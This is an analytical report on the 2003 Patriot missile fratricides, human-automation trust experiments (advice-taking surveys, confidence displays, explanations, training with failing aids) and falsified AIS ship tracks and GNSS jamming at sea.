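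The other F/A-18 survived. About 100 miles to the south, officers at a third battery saw that aircraft's symbol change from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that these officers had orders to launch but examined the flight data first and did not fire. They were further from the front and had more time. Riggs's details need some caution, since one passage of his article says the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile and another says a ballistic missile, while the official inquiries say an anti-radiation missile. But if this story is right, the track data contained enough information for officers to avoid at least one mistaken shot.

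### One error in 20,500 flights

In 30 days of war, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* mentions six more Iraqi missiles that crews ignored because of where they would land. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. By Bayes's rule, with so few real targets among so many friendly aircraft, a large share of the shots could be wrong even if the error rate were very low.

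American Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. The two errors came in 41,000 sorties, or one per 20,500. The table shows how the share of wrong engagements changes with the error rate, and what that share would have been if Iraq had fired 900 missiles (an invented figure) and Patriot had engaged them all.

| Errors | Wrong engagements with 9 enemy missiles | Wrong engagements with 900 enemy missiles |
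|---|---|---|
| 1 per 41,000 sorties | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 901 (0.1%) |
| 1 per 20,500 sorties | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 of 902 (0.2%) |
| 1 per 4,100 sorties | 10 of 19 (53%) | 10 of 910 (1.1%) |

This is only an illustration, because the two errors had different causes and so don't share a single error rate, and two events would be too few to estimate one anyway. But it shows why the same software could be acceptable in a heavy missile attack, where the Board thought automatic operation was suitable, and dangerous among many friendly aircraft. The error rate per radar contact was much lower still. The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries, and the Board put the number of possible contacts with friendly aircraft in the millions.

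The missile symbols on the screens were wrong much more often than the crews' shots. Riggs puts the number of false missile tracks in the hundreds. If there were 300 false tracks and 15 Iraqi missiles, about one missile symbol in 21 was genuine. Crews fired at very few of the false tracks, probably in part because they were sceptical, though many of the tracks may have vanished before anyone could fire.

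Bertuccelli wondered why crews used automatic mode at all when they knew about ghost tracks. One reason he considered was that a missed missile might kill thousands of people, while a mistaken shot would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile kills 1,000 people and a mistaken shot kills 10, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 1%. Most missiles kill far fewer than 1,000 people. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software. Using those 28 deaths and the Tornado's two raises the threshold to about 7%. Both calculations assume that the crew must decide immediately whether to fire. If a few seconds spent on the track data can show whether the missile is real, checking first will usually be better.

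### Why the crews fired

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the response. His team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

Vane was asking about vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something that rarely happens. It is a known weakness of supervisory control, in which software does the work while a person monitors it and steps in when necessary. With nine missile engagements spread over about 60 batteries, most crews would have had nothing to shoot at for the whole month. But the crews in these two shootdowns noticed the symbols and reacted quickly, so boredom does not explain what happened. Hawley mostly explains why they did not check the symbols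 well enough.

He traced the problem back over two decades. Designers had automated what they could and left operators to handle the rest, without establishing whether they could. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed this nor covered it in crews' training or procedures. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted of "rote drills", and the Army's personnel system put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

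The British inquiry supports much of this. It found that Patriot crews learned to fire early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. CSET compares the Army with the Navy, whose Aegis system can also fire automatically. Several sailors help identify a track even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and a 1991 Navy manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty. However, the Vincennes also had Aegis, and its crew's judgement was less accurate than the computer's data.

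The battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had questioned some of the tracks its Patriot system displayed. Before the invasion, Riggs was in its command post when a missile symbol appeared and an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. An officer wrote daily reports about false tracks, and the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but an internal Army report found that word of this had not reached Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice.

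These soldiers knew the display could be wrong, but nobody had taught them how to tell when it was. By Riggs's account, the track on 2 April looked unlike any false one they had seen. Several batteries were tracking it, and the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. The next day, the same battery's screen showed 15 missiles at once while the crew were out of contact with the command post. They had authority to fire but no longer trusted the system, and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but a real missile among them would have got through.

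The Board ranked failed IFF first on its list of shortfalls, poor links between units second, and automatic operation and trusting crews third. On the second, it wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. This order fits the Tornado shootdown, because a working transponder would have prevented it regardless of the crew's training. Without a proper link to other units, a more sceptical crew would have had little to check the label against.

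That explanation fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well. If the track was false, there was no transponder to query. The links between the batteries and the command post were working and spread the error. A link to a unit with a different kind of information, such as the fighters' planned route, might have helped, but another battery reporting the same missile made things worse. Hawley's account explains more of this case, since a better-trained director might have remembered what "ready" would do.

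*Machine Failing* looks for causes in how the Army buys software. Developers settled Patriot's requirements at the start, and soldiers tried the system only near the end, when changes were expensive. The study quotes Hawley on an early control panel, which the Army fielded despite its sensitivity: "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." This process helps explain how known faults lasted for years, though ghost tracks that depended on several radars working close together might have been hard to find in any test.

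### What the Army changed

The Army's board of inquiry wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. The Air Force, which controlled air defence operations, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles to shoot down.

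To address the Tornado's fault, British commanders called for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with controllers after each take-off. The Board wanted the Pentagon to fix mode 4, create safe corridors for returning aircraft and give operators more control over Patriot. Its full report asked for training with "unbriefed surprises", so that crews would face confusing situations before they went to war. Psychologists have tested whether such exposure to a system's errors helps people catch them.

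The Army also planned a fire coordination centre for each battalion, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis ship, because it no longer thought two people in a van could run an engagement alone. It tested the centre in 2006 with new Patriot software. Hawley's team, which evaluated the soldiers' performance, was alarmed before the test began because crews were completing their training events without reaching the required skill. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly associated tracks, were "still all-too-frequent". Organisers rewrote parts of the test to suit what the crews could do.

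The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new software than the existing standard provided. The evaluators could require the equipment's managers to produce a plan for fixing it, but they had no such power over the commands responsible for training.

In 2017 Hawley wrote that the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. The Army had added oversight of decisions to fire and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors now taught soldiers to check the system's classification of a track by querying its data. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred when tests departed from the script. He had come to think it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably.

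Hawley is not a neutral judge, because he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and it ignored him. But he also criticised his own profession for overlooking the problem during 20 years of work on Patriot, and the errors in later tests are stronger evidence than an explanation written after the event.

By 2020, according to Brookings, the Army's manual had a firmer rule that allowed crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". Crews could still choose automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically did. The rule therefore protects an aircraft only if the crew or the software has recognised it as an aircraft. In 2003 the software labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, so the rule would not have applied to either shootdown.

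## Experiments on identifying targets with a fallible adviser

In 2003 Patriot crews first trusted their screens too readily, and then one crew stopped trusting its screen at all. Researchers cannot tell from accidents like these whether a different display or different training would have helped, because they cannot repeat the events with that change. In an experiment, they know which advice is wrong and can give the same wrong advice to many people with different displays or training.

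### More doubt and better doubt

A commander can easily make operators more suspicious, but that is only useful if they direct the suspicion at false or fabricated tracks. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separately measures how suspicious operators are overall and how well they tell those tracks from real ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator accepts 95% of real tracks and 80% of fabricated ones. After a general warning that the enemy is planting tracks, the operator accepts 70% of real tracks and 50% of fabricated ones. If the display instead shows each track's provenance, the operator accepts 93% of real tracks and 40% of fabricated ones.

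The theory assumes that each track strikes the operator as more or less genuine. Real tracks seem more genuine on average, but the two bell-shaped ranges overlap, and the operator accepts every track above some threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of real tracks accepted) − z(share of fabricated tracks accepted)

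Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. Someone who is only guessing has a d′ of 0. The last two columns of the table assume that 10 of 1,000 tracks are fabricated.

| | Real accepted | Fabricated accepted | d′ | Real tracks rejected, of 990 | Fabricated tracks accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual display | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | 50 | 8 |
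| General warning | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | 297 | 5 |
| Provenance display | 93% | 40% | 1.73 | 69 | 4 |

The warning raised the operator's threshold but also made discrimination worse. If d′ had stayed at 0.80, an operator who accepted only 50% of fabricated tracks would have accepted 79% of real ones. With the warning, the operator rejects three more fabricated tracks but also about 250 more real ones. With the provenance display, the operator rejects four more fabricated tracks and about 20 more real ones, which might still be too many if those 20 include incoming missiles.

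### A survey in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The clues were wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In each test round, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.

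In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the person could keep their first answer or change it. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still going through it. They randomized these descriptions and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for a fully tested adviser than for one still in training. Among fully tested advisers they followed the human most, but among those still in training they followed the AI more. People who did well in practice switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

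Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how much people already knew about AI. They combined quiz scores, familiarity with AI and experience with it into one index. By their estimate, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, people in the middle 25%, and people at the top 16%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

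The curve is less certain for people with the highest scores. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86. The model used to estimate these percentages also allowed only one smooth bend in the curve. Researchers cannot randomly assign people a background in AI, so something that goes with it, such as a technical job, might explain the difference.

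A larger problem is that the count of switches includes people who dropped a wrong answer for a right one, which is good use of the adviser rather than over-reliance. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5, so most people had good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training. They could not know that it was right only about half the time.

An appendix comes closer to measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad. It examines cases where AI advice led people who had done badly during practice to change a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one. Among those with the least background in AI, about 50% of these changes were for the better, no more than chance. Among those with the most, the figure was nearly 70%. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge of AI helps people judge which advice to doubt, though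 the data are again sparse at the upper end.

### The West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for soldiers because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this task. To test this, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same exercise in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

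The groups differed a good deal. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public. They changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, against 23%. (Another passage in the paper gives 6.5% and 11.6%, which is a similar ratio.)

To study mistakes, Kahn and colleagues examined the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer for themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, but the advice was right in about half of the rounds. The estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public in rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The real gap may be wider, because people with more correct first answers have more chances to give one up after wrong advice.

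Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad. The counts do not support this. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and the advice came from an AI in four rounds out of nine, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. They count 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the cadet. About 258 of the 516 would have had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected it nine times in ten. It is more likely that in most of the 229 rounds the cadet already had the right answer and kept it.

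Their historical example of rejected advice is also doubtful. They write that the Vincennes's crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner, but identifying the type of aircraft was the crew's job.

The result on wrong advice is more reliable, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military education caused it. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when people had seen much more of AI. The cadets were also more often men (72%, against 43% of the public sample), and fewer than half of those invited took part.

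The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), while the matched public barely distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see this as better calibration. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but both advisers were right equally often, so the cadets were relying on how the advisers were described.

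Both surveys were timed, but participants were under little pressure compared with a Patriot crew. They had no second job to do, no colleague shouting, and nothing to lose, and the median cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. Because the experimenters assigned the advisers at random, the surveys are good evidence of how a description changes people's willingness to follow advice, but poor evidence of how often a crew would follow a wrong label in combat. They also could not measure errors of omission, because they showed participants every aircraft they had to identify.

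The timing of the advice also matters. Everyone in the surveys answered before seeing it, whereas a fused display usually shows the label and the symbol together.

More realistic tests tend to be small. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 soldiers wearing goggles that dimmed their view fired live ammunition from rifles with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both visibility and the aid's reliability affected whom they shot at, but 12 people are too few to show much about how soldiers differ from one another.

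### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

A soldier who knows that an aid is well tested still has to decide how to interpret each answer. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment in which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied this with a simulated aid that told friend from foe. The aid was always correct when it identified a soldier as friendly, but when it answered "unknown", the soldier might be friendly, hostile or neutral, which makes that answer about as ambiguous as a missing IFF reply. Half the participants learned how often an "unknown" was an enemy, and this improved their trust and reliance.

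Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson followed this up by comparing four ways to show the aid's reliability. They used either a pie chart or a random mesh pattern, and either combined it with the rest of the display or kept it separate. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately and told friend from foe better with the mesh than with the pie chart, and with the combined display than with the separate one. This suggests that operators should not have to look away from a symbol to find out how far to trust it.

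Other experiments found no benefit. Fletcher and colleagues asked people to find targets among simulated sonar returns and drew rings to show how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not improve people's ability to tell targets from noise. Bagheri and Jamieson told people that an automatic monitor was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" reliable, but saw no gain over an earlier study in which people knew nothing about its reliability.

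Du and colleagues thought that the results conflicted partly because researchers had given people different kinds of numbers. Bagheri and Jamieson's figure was a hit rate, the share of real problems that the machine catches. An operator looking at an alarm needs the predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. In Du and colleagues' example, an airport scanner correctly identifies 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags, and 1% of bags contain a threat. By Bayes's rule, only 16% of its alarms are real. Someone who knows only the 95% has to estimate how common threats are and then calculate the predictive value mentally, and people do both poorly.

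They tested this with 60 university students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while a detector searched photographs from drones for a person. Students could trust the detector or switch screens and look for themselves, which interrupted the joystick task. These are the results with the less reliable of two detectors:

| What students learned about the detector | Left the photographs unchecked when it was silent | Accuracy in finding threats | Combined score, out of 15 |
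|---|---|---|---|
| 54% of its alarms and 92% of its silences are correct | 84% | 86% | 11.0 |
| It is right 74% of the time overall | 47% | 84% | 10.6 |
| It catches 87% of threats and passes 69% of harmless scenes | 38% | 85% | 9.9 |

Students given predictive values did much less needless checking, which helped them with the joystick task, but the kind of number made no significant difference to how well they found threats or how much they said they trusted the detector. Du and colleagues regard the 84% as close to an ideal of 92%, but someone who cannot tell which of the detector's silences are misses should check either every time or never, depending on how harmful a missed threat would be. On a warship, it might be right to check every time.

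All these figures are averages, and an aid may perform better in some conditions than in others. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots deal with ice on an aircraft. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its current confidence. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more willing to reverse their first response when it did not work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

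This is some of the best evidence for a confidence display, because the participants were skilled, the task was realistic and the measure was whether the aircraft kept flying. Lee and See's idea of temporal specificity would also predict this result, since the pilots could trust the aid more at some moments than at others. The pilots also had an advantage over a radar operator, because they could soon tell from the aircraft whether the aid had been right.

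Recent tests with AI are less consistent. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, whereas asking people about their own confidence changed little. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low stated confidence made clinicians trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer over a diagnosis. The researchers also found a small drop in performance, which they attributed to over-reliance because people tend to accept high-confidence answers without examining them. Showing a confidence score may therefore lead people to check low-scoring answers carefully but accept high-scoring ones too readily.

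### Explanations, and judging first

Software can also explain a label like the one on the Tornado, but explanations have a poor record of making people reject bad advice. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This measure, like switching, counts agreement with good advice as well as bad.

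*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) more clearly separates the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation. People answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and then its explanation. The prediction made them more accurate. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. On a warship, such an explanation would make an officer more willing to act on a wrong label.

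*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. By that standard, "hostile because of its speed and heading" would be little use to a Patriot crew, who would still have to judge what the speed and heading meant. "No reply to IFF; this battery has not loaded the mode 1 codes" would be much easier to use.

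The phrasing of advice may matter as well. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who had to send either medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. Both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when a biased system recommended what to do, but kept to their own unbiased judgement when the same system only flagged a feature of the case. An air defence display could likewise show "descending, no IFF reply" and leave the crew to decide whether the track is a missile. However, the crew could then ignore good flags as easily as bad ones, and may not have time to turn flags into a decision.

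Another approach makes people think before they can accept the machine's answer. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Some withhold the AI's recommendation until the person has given a judgement, and others have the person explain why the recommendation might be wrong, as the Navy's crystal ball exercise did. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three forcing designs with two kinds of simple explanation and with no AI at all. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did. But operators tend to find ways round safeguards they dislike, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in this line of research, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

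Not every experiment has found this benefit. *AI Watchdog* cites one with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The designs did especially poorly with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. The value of a forced first answer also depends on the evidence behind it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of accepting conflicting advice by about 42%, so confident people tend to keep their first answer whether or not it is right.

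For operators to judge a track themselves first, a fused display would have to show the track's movement and replies before its identity. A watch team with several quiet minutes could work that way, but a crew with only ten seconds could not. A crew with forty aircraft on the screen could do it only for the few it might shoot at.

### Practising with an aid that fails

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board asked for training with surprises. Researchers in Berlin had begun testing a version of this idea in a simulated spacecraft. Students monitored its air supply with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. They could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, while also doing other small tasks.

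In an early experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper told all participants that the aid could fail, and let only some see it identify the wrong fault during training. That group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid reported nothing.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tried the reverse in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They told every student that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

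| | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The first row shows that a warning alone had little effect. After one real failure, the warned students had learned almost as much as the others had learned from training. But the training gave no visible protection against a new kind of error. Students who had learned that the aid could fail to give advice when it should still believed the advice it did give.

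Only 23 students' results counted, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. However, the earlier experiment found the same gap in the other direction, which makes the pattern more believable. Bahner and colleagues see an advantage in this pattern, since people who distrust only the function that failed can keep using the rest. They recommend letting trainees see every function fail, which is feasible for faults because engineers can list them. Instructors can also put fabricated tracks into an exercise, but an adversary has a strong incentive to choose a deception the instructors did not think of.

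People who have seen an aid make an error are much less likely to follow the same kind of error later. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students a similar aid that eventually offered a false diagnosis. Of the 44 who had already seen one false diagnosis that day, 2 followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%). Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between made no significant difference.

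Reichenbach and colleagues also asked the 11 students who went wrong what they had looked at. Six had not checked everything they needed to. The other five had opened every reading that contradicted the aid, but four seemed to have taken in little or none of what they saw, an effect the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". A provenance display could fail in the same way if an officer opened the list of a track's sources but did not notice that the only source was another ship. A log might record only that the officer had opened it.

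*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results are less bleak, since a single bad experience cut one kind of error by more than three-quarters. But some students still made mistakes, and the protection was narrow. The experiments also did not test whether it would last through six months of uneventful watches.

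### Confidence scores when an adversary shapes the input

Few of these experiments included an opponent. In most, the aid was wrong because the experimenter had introduced errors at random or on a schedule, or because the problem was hard. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) comes closer to including an opponent, since its operators judge simulated attacks on drones. It compares explanations given in a chat with those on a dashboard, and it separates warranted from blind reliance by recording each operator's decision before and after using the explanations.

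An adversary's errors are different, because the adversary can choose the cases in which the machine is confidently wrong. In an invented example, a classifier gives 1,000 ordinary tracks in a month a confidence of 0.95, and 950 of the labels are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. One night an adversary plants 40 tracks that imitate textbook fighters, and 10 genuine tracks appear beside them. All 50 get a score of 0.95, but only about 10 of the labels are right. This can happen without a software malfunction because the score is based on how often labels were right for similar inputs in the past, and those inputs came from real aircraft.

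The score therefore leaves out the chance that somebody made the input look this way, and testing on ordinary traffic cannot measure that chance. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did not have this problem, because the icing they faced was not the work of an adversary looking for weaknesses in a neural network.

A fabricated track can score higher than a real one. Real aircraft turn, fade and pass behind hills, which makes their tracks irregular, but an adversary can fabricate a track without these irregularities. If 80% of real tracks and 95% of fabricated ones get a high score, an operator who accepts only high-scoring tracks has a d′ of −0.80, which is worse than guessing. The operator would do better to accept only low-scoring tracks, yet the display would feel helpful, unlike a general warning.

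An adversary who can't forge a convincing track might instead use jamming to lower the confidence scores of genuine ones. If officers respond as the clinicians did, they will then agree with the display less and take longer to decide, and a delay of a few minutes may be all the attacker needs.

Explanations derived from the same input have the same weakness, and the Navy's evidence panel would have had it too. An operator needs quick access to evidence from a different source, such as a display that hides a ship's broadcast position and shows only what radar detected there. If the adversary has also falsified the radar data, this check will make the operator more confident in a false track.

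## Fabricated ship positions, and whether fusion exposes them

Much of what a shipping display shows is reported by the ships themselves rather than measured from outside by radar. Large vessels on international voyages must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio that broadcasts an identity number, position, course and speed. Other ships, shore stations and satellites receive these messages, and displays show the reported position as a labelled symbol.

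AIS exists to prevent collisions, so its designers made it easy for any nearby ship to read. The messages are unencrypted and carry no proof of who sent them. A receiver can check that a message has the right format, but not that it came from the named ship or that the ship is at the reported position. The law firm HFW notes that the international collision regulations require crews to use all available means to judge the risk of collision, and that they mention radar but not AIS.

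A broadcast position can be wrong for several reasons. A faulty transmitter may reverse the coordinates and put a ship in the Himalayas, which is easy to spot. Interference may give the ship's satellite receiver a false position, which its AIS then broadcasts. A crew may lie, as when four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the Black Sea in early 2023 while they were hundreds of miles away, according to Global Fishing Watch, which monitors activity at sea. In all these cases a real ship is sending messages, but in 2021 investigators found tracks of warships that had apparently sent none.

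### Warships that never left port

Early on 19 June 2021, the tracking website MarineTraffic showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen approaching Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Bateman (2021) reported in *HMS Defender* that a live webcam showed both ships docked in Odessa, about 300 kilometres away. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* reports that the false tracks came within two nautical miles of the Russian naval base, and describes a similar false track of an American destroyer soon afterwards.

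Checking a second tracking site would not have exposed the false positions. According to Sealinka (2021), a blog repost of a USNI News report, a receiving station near Odessa had supplied the positions to MarineTraffic, and other tracking sites showed them too. These sites exchange data, so their agreement was weak evidence that the positions were real. The webcam was useful because it did not rely on AIS.

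Few ships are in view of a webcam, so investigators needed another way to identify false positions on the open sea. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, by the analyst Bjorn Bergman, explains how they found one. The first clue came from sailing boats that appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although shore antennas with a range of about 60 miles had supposedly received their signals. The boats were entries in simulated races, and somebody had fed their positions into a public AIS site alongside real traffic.

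A Swedish newspaper reported that nine Swedish naval vessels had appeared on AIS in February 2021 as if on manoeuvres, and the navy confirmed that the positions were false. An AIS message contains more technical detail than a map displays, and Bergman used that detail to find a pattern in the false messages that the ships' genuine ones lacked. He searched a global database for the same pattern and found it in track segments recorded between August 2020 and July 2021 from nearly 100 vessels, almost all of them naval.

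To test the result, Bergman compared tracks with satellite images taken at the same moment. One track showed the American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen in the North Sea. The radar image showed nothing at the 100-metre ship's supposed position, though it clearly showed two fishing trawlers nearby, 35 and 27 metres long. The track then entered the Baltic four days before a genuine message placed the ship off Virginia, and the ship would have had to average close to 40 knots to make that voyage. Another image showed empty sea where AIS had placed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other large warships.

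Bergman confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven navies in this way. He also checked the same ships when their messages looked normal, and each time a vessel appeared in the right place. This rules out the possibility that the satellites were bad at detecting these ships.

The evidence for the other 80 or so is weaker. For instance, no image coincided with the track that put the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters, so Bergman relied on the message pattern and the lack of any Russian reaction or news coverage. The inference is reasonable, but a navy might have reasons to keep quiet about a real incursion.

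Only shore stations, not satellites, had reported the suspect positions. One station in Poland had supposedly picked up a ship more than 300 miles away, near Kiel. Both facts suggest that somebody added the tracks to the data after the stations received it. But some of the stations were close enough to have received a real ship's signal, and Bergman could not establish how the false data got in. No one knows who did it, either. The BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* reports that some experts suspected Russia. Two of the ships with suspect tracks were Russian, though a culprit might have included those as cover.

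The Ministry of Defence told the BBC that the false tracks had no "operational impact" on the carrier's group, but that manipulating AIS "could result in a serious incident". Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, said that warships would never use AIS in times of tension and war. The false tracks were therefore most likely to mislead people with no sensors of their own, such as journalists and analysts using public maps.

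On 23 June, four days after the false track showed it approaching Sevastopol, the Defender really did leave Odessa and passed about 1.8 nautical miles inside the disputed waters off Crimea. Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. Bergman thinks that if the ship had not been broadcasting its position, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively. People who had seen the earlier false track might have believed the new one.

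### Satellite navigation in the Gulf

The false warship tracks did not deceive the ships' own crews, who knew they were in port, but interference with satellite navigation can deceive a crew. Jamming drowns out the signals from GPS and similar systems, so the ship's receiver loses its position. Spoofing gives the receiver false signals, so it reports a wrong position that may look normal.

Interference in the Gulf was serious before the war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026. Qatar temporarily restricted sailing at night in October 2025 because of it, according to RICS's *Geospatial Professional Practice Update & Latest Regional Developments* (2026). In March 2026, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) reported about 1,000 ships affected in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. The laboratory's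 Todd Humphreys thought both sides were probably responsible, since Gulf states may jam their own coasts to divert Iranian drones. By November, jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, according to Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). Many of these ships must have been at anchor or elsewhere in the region, because only about 138 a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz even in 2025, before the war.

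Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* reports that 212 of 271 respondents to a survey by the Royal Institute of Navigation, a British professional body, had experienced interference. But according to Crew Mirror's *RIN's Survey to Explore Maritime GNSS Interference Challenges*, the institute aimed the survey at people who had encountered interference, so the figure cannot be read as the share of all mariners affected.

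The institute's findings about equipment are more useful. The RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026) reproduces the institute's warning that radars, radios, speed logs and ships' clocks often depend on satellite signals, although many do not need them for their main function. Harding reports that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation. The institute's Ivana-Maria Carionni-Burnett, a ship's captain, says such techniques cannot overcome the problem when satellite receivers are "baked in" to a ship's critical systems. Retraining can still help a crew find the ship's position, but it will not restore a radio or clock that has stopped working properly.

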